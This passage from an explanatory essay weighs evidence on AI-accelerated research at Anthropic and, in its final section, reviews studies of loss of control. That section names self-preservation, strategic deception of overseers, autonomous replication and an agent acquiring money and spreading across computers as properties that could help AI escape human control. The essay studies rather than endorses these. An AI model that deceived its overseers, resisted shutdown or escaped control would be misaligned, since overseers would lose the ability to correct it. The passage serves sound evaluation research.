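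It is also doubtful that a general index can show whether this threshold has been met, because METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caveat that messier work may not have sped up as much. If that work is the slow part of research, an index that leaves it out could rise twice as fast while the company's real progress sped up much less. The index may also understate progress by missing some of the most important gains. Scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

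Toby Ord reads the same line differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and are only the part that Anthropic left in the public report. Ord's point still counts against the public case, but outsiders can't weigh it against evidence they haven't seen.

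METR says that its redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers have to trust METR on this, which METR agrees is far from ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions make the evidence hardest to check where the decision matters most.

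The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and describe individual productivity rather than the company's. Work that AI doesn't speed up could explain the gap between 12 and 1.9. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be 1.9 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the work divides like this, and people may instead have overestimated their gains.

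Anthropic also tests more directly how well a model could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system named Model 2. Zvi suggests that Model 2 may be highly specialised for internal work. If so, its general score could understate how much it helps Anthropic's research. A threshold for research should depend on that help, regardless of the model's average across other fields.

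On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen from current models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's direction.

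Deciding based on expectations makes sense if safeguards take months to build. A company that waited until a released model clearly passed the line would be late, especially if its strongest models were unreleased. But outsiders can't check such a decision as easily as a test result, and Anthropic could just as easily have used the same uncertainty to delay. According to Rodriguez, the company had planned to have much stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by this point. In the prospectus, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

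### How well tests predict loss of control

The evidence on loss of control, the danger that first led researchers to test autonomy, is thinner than the evidence on security or research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including agency, autonomous replication, self-preservation and strategic deception. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to assess loss of control as a systemic risk.

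Three of the reviewers independently rated every study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any point, they classed its evidence as "speculative", however good it was on the others. This minimum rule is sensible here because a strength on one point, such as realism, doesn't make up for a failure on another, such as measuring the wrong property.

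The reviewers rated loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. For autonomous replication, they found only two studies, which pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence as speculative. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the balance of evidence was slightly negative. They rated no study highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world.

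Uuk and colleagues gave low ratings mainly because of weaknesses in the studies, not because experiments showed that models were harmless. They don't claim that autonomy in programming or puzzles fails to spread to more dangerous abilities. The evidence leaves open whether an agent that does well in a narrow test could sustain itself in the world. It also covers systems only up to the middle of 2025, well before the models that prompted OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions.

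The choice of studies could have made the danger look greater than it is. The reviewers picked them partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than null results. Taking a maximum creates a similar bias, because the most impressive of many results tends to overstate the truth. Even with this bias, the evidence reached only "weakly plausible". But artificial tests may miss abilities that would appear in real use, so the two errors could partly cancel out.

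The review also rates each property separately and doesn't model how they combine. An agent that deceives its overseers but can't run copies of itself poses a different problem from one that can do both, and a person who wanted the agent to escape could supply the missing ability. A realistic test would have to let an agent try to deceive people, acquire money and spread across real computers. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may never be able to run such a test for the most dangerous properties.
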